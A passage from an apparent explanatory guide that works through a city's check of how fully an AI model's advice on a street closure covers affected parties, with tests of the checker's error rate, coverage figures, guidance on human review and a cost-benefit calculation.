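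**Test of the checker.** The city makes 14 copies of the response, each with one planted omission, and runs the judge model five times on each copy. The judge detects the omission in 63 of the 70 runs. The city also runs the judge 20 times on the intact response, and it wrongly marks a party as missing in 28 of the 280 decisions. Both error rates are 10%, so the city decides to use the judge's output as a list for a clerk to review.

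**Naming.** The judge has to quote the response for every party it marks as present. It marks eight as present and six as missing. The clerk confirms the eight quotes but finds that taxi drivers, marked as missing, appear in the response as "cabs", which brings the number present to nine. The response also names tram passengers, but the city has no trams, so validity is 9 out of 10.

**Stakes and influence.** The clerk finds a stated stake for seven parties. The city then changes each party's stake in turn and runs the model 50 times on each of the two versions. It does the same with the color of the bollards as a placebo, for 1,500 runs in all. Because there are 14 opportunities for a false result by chance, the city counts a shift in the advice only if it exceeds three standard errors. Changing the stake produces a shift that large for four parties.

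| Parties | Result |
|---|---|
| Merchants, pedestrians, delivery drivers, disabled visitors | Stake stated, and the advice depends on it |
| Residents who lose parking, cyclists, bus passengers | Stake stated, but no detectable effect on the advice |
| Ambulance crews, taxi drivers | Named only |
| Households on Mill Street, dialysis patients, waste collectors, churchgoers who park outside on Sundays, people who sleep in the shop doorways | Not mentioned |

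The coverage figures are 9/14, 7/14 and 4/14, or 64%, 50% and 29%. If the response also missed the one party that the estimate suggests is still unknown, they would be 60%, 47% and 27%. The city writes up the result like this:

> Within the stated scope, the response named 9 of the 14 known parties (64%) and said what 7 of the 14 could gain or lose (50%). Its advice depended on what was at stake for 4 (29%). It did not mention households on Mill Street, dialysis patients, waste collectors, Sunday churchgoers or people who sleep in the shop doorways. It named ambulance crews but did not say how they would get through, and the advice did not detectably change when we made the street their only exit. From two lists, we estimate that ours is missing about one party, but it may be missing more because both lists could have missed the same people. In testing, the checker overlooked 10% of planted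 omissions. A clerk confirmed each of the 9 parties we counted as named. We have not assessed whether the plan would leave anyone better off.

A reader can dispute any line of this. "All affected parties considered" would have been shorter, and false.

Once the city gives the model the five names, the revised response will probably mention all 14 parties, so the city should be careful about how it uses the next score. Whether the advice changes is more informative. The city also has to look for newly affected parties before it grades the revision. For example, if the new plan lets vans in at 6 a.m., people who live above the shops will hear them.

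### When a person should review the result

The ambulance finding should go to someone at the ambulance service, whatever the overall score. More generally, a person should review the result when a mistake could cause serious or permanent harm, when an essential party gets no more than a mention, when the checker did badly at detecting seeded omissions of the party in question, or when two judges disagree. If one group gains at another's expense, someone with the authority to make that trade-off has to decide, because a measure of coverage doesn't show whether the trade-off is acceptable.

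The reviewer needs the response and the reference list as well as the score, because people overlook omissions too. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They caught omissions and other mistakes at similar rates. A reviewer who knows the street can also add to the list.

Most questions justify far less work than this. For a two-day trial closure that the city can end with a phone call, it may be enough to ask a second model to list the affected parties and compare its list with the response. Price also matters for routine checks. Fox and colleagues' fact-by-fact method cost $0.45 per note and their long prompt about $0.05, so at those prices checking 10,000 responses would cost $4,500 with the fact-by-fact method or about $500 with the long prompt.

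A rough calculation can help with the cases in between. Suppose the full check costs $3,000, mostly in staff time, and has a 5% chance of finding an omission that changes the decision. If the better decision would save $10,000, the check is worth $500 on average, so the city should skip it. If the better decision would save $200,000, the check is worth $10,000 and the city should run it. The savings should include avoided losses to people outside city hall, such as a family's lost sleep, even though the city wouldn't pay for those losses.
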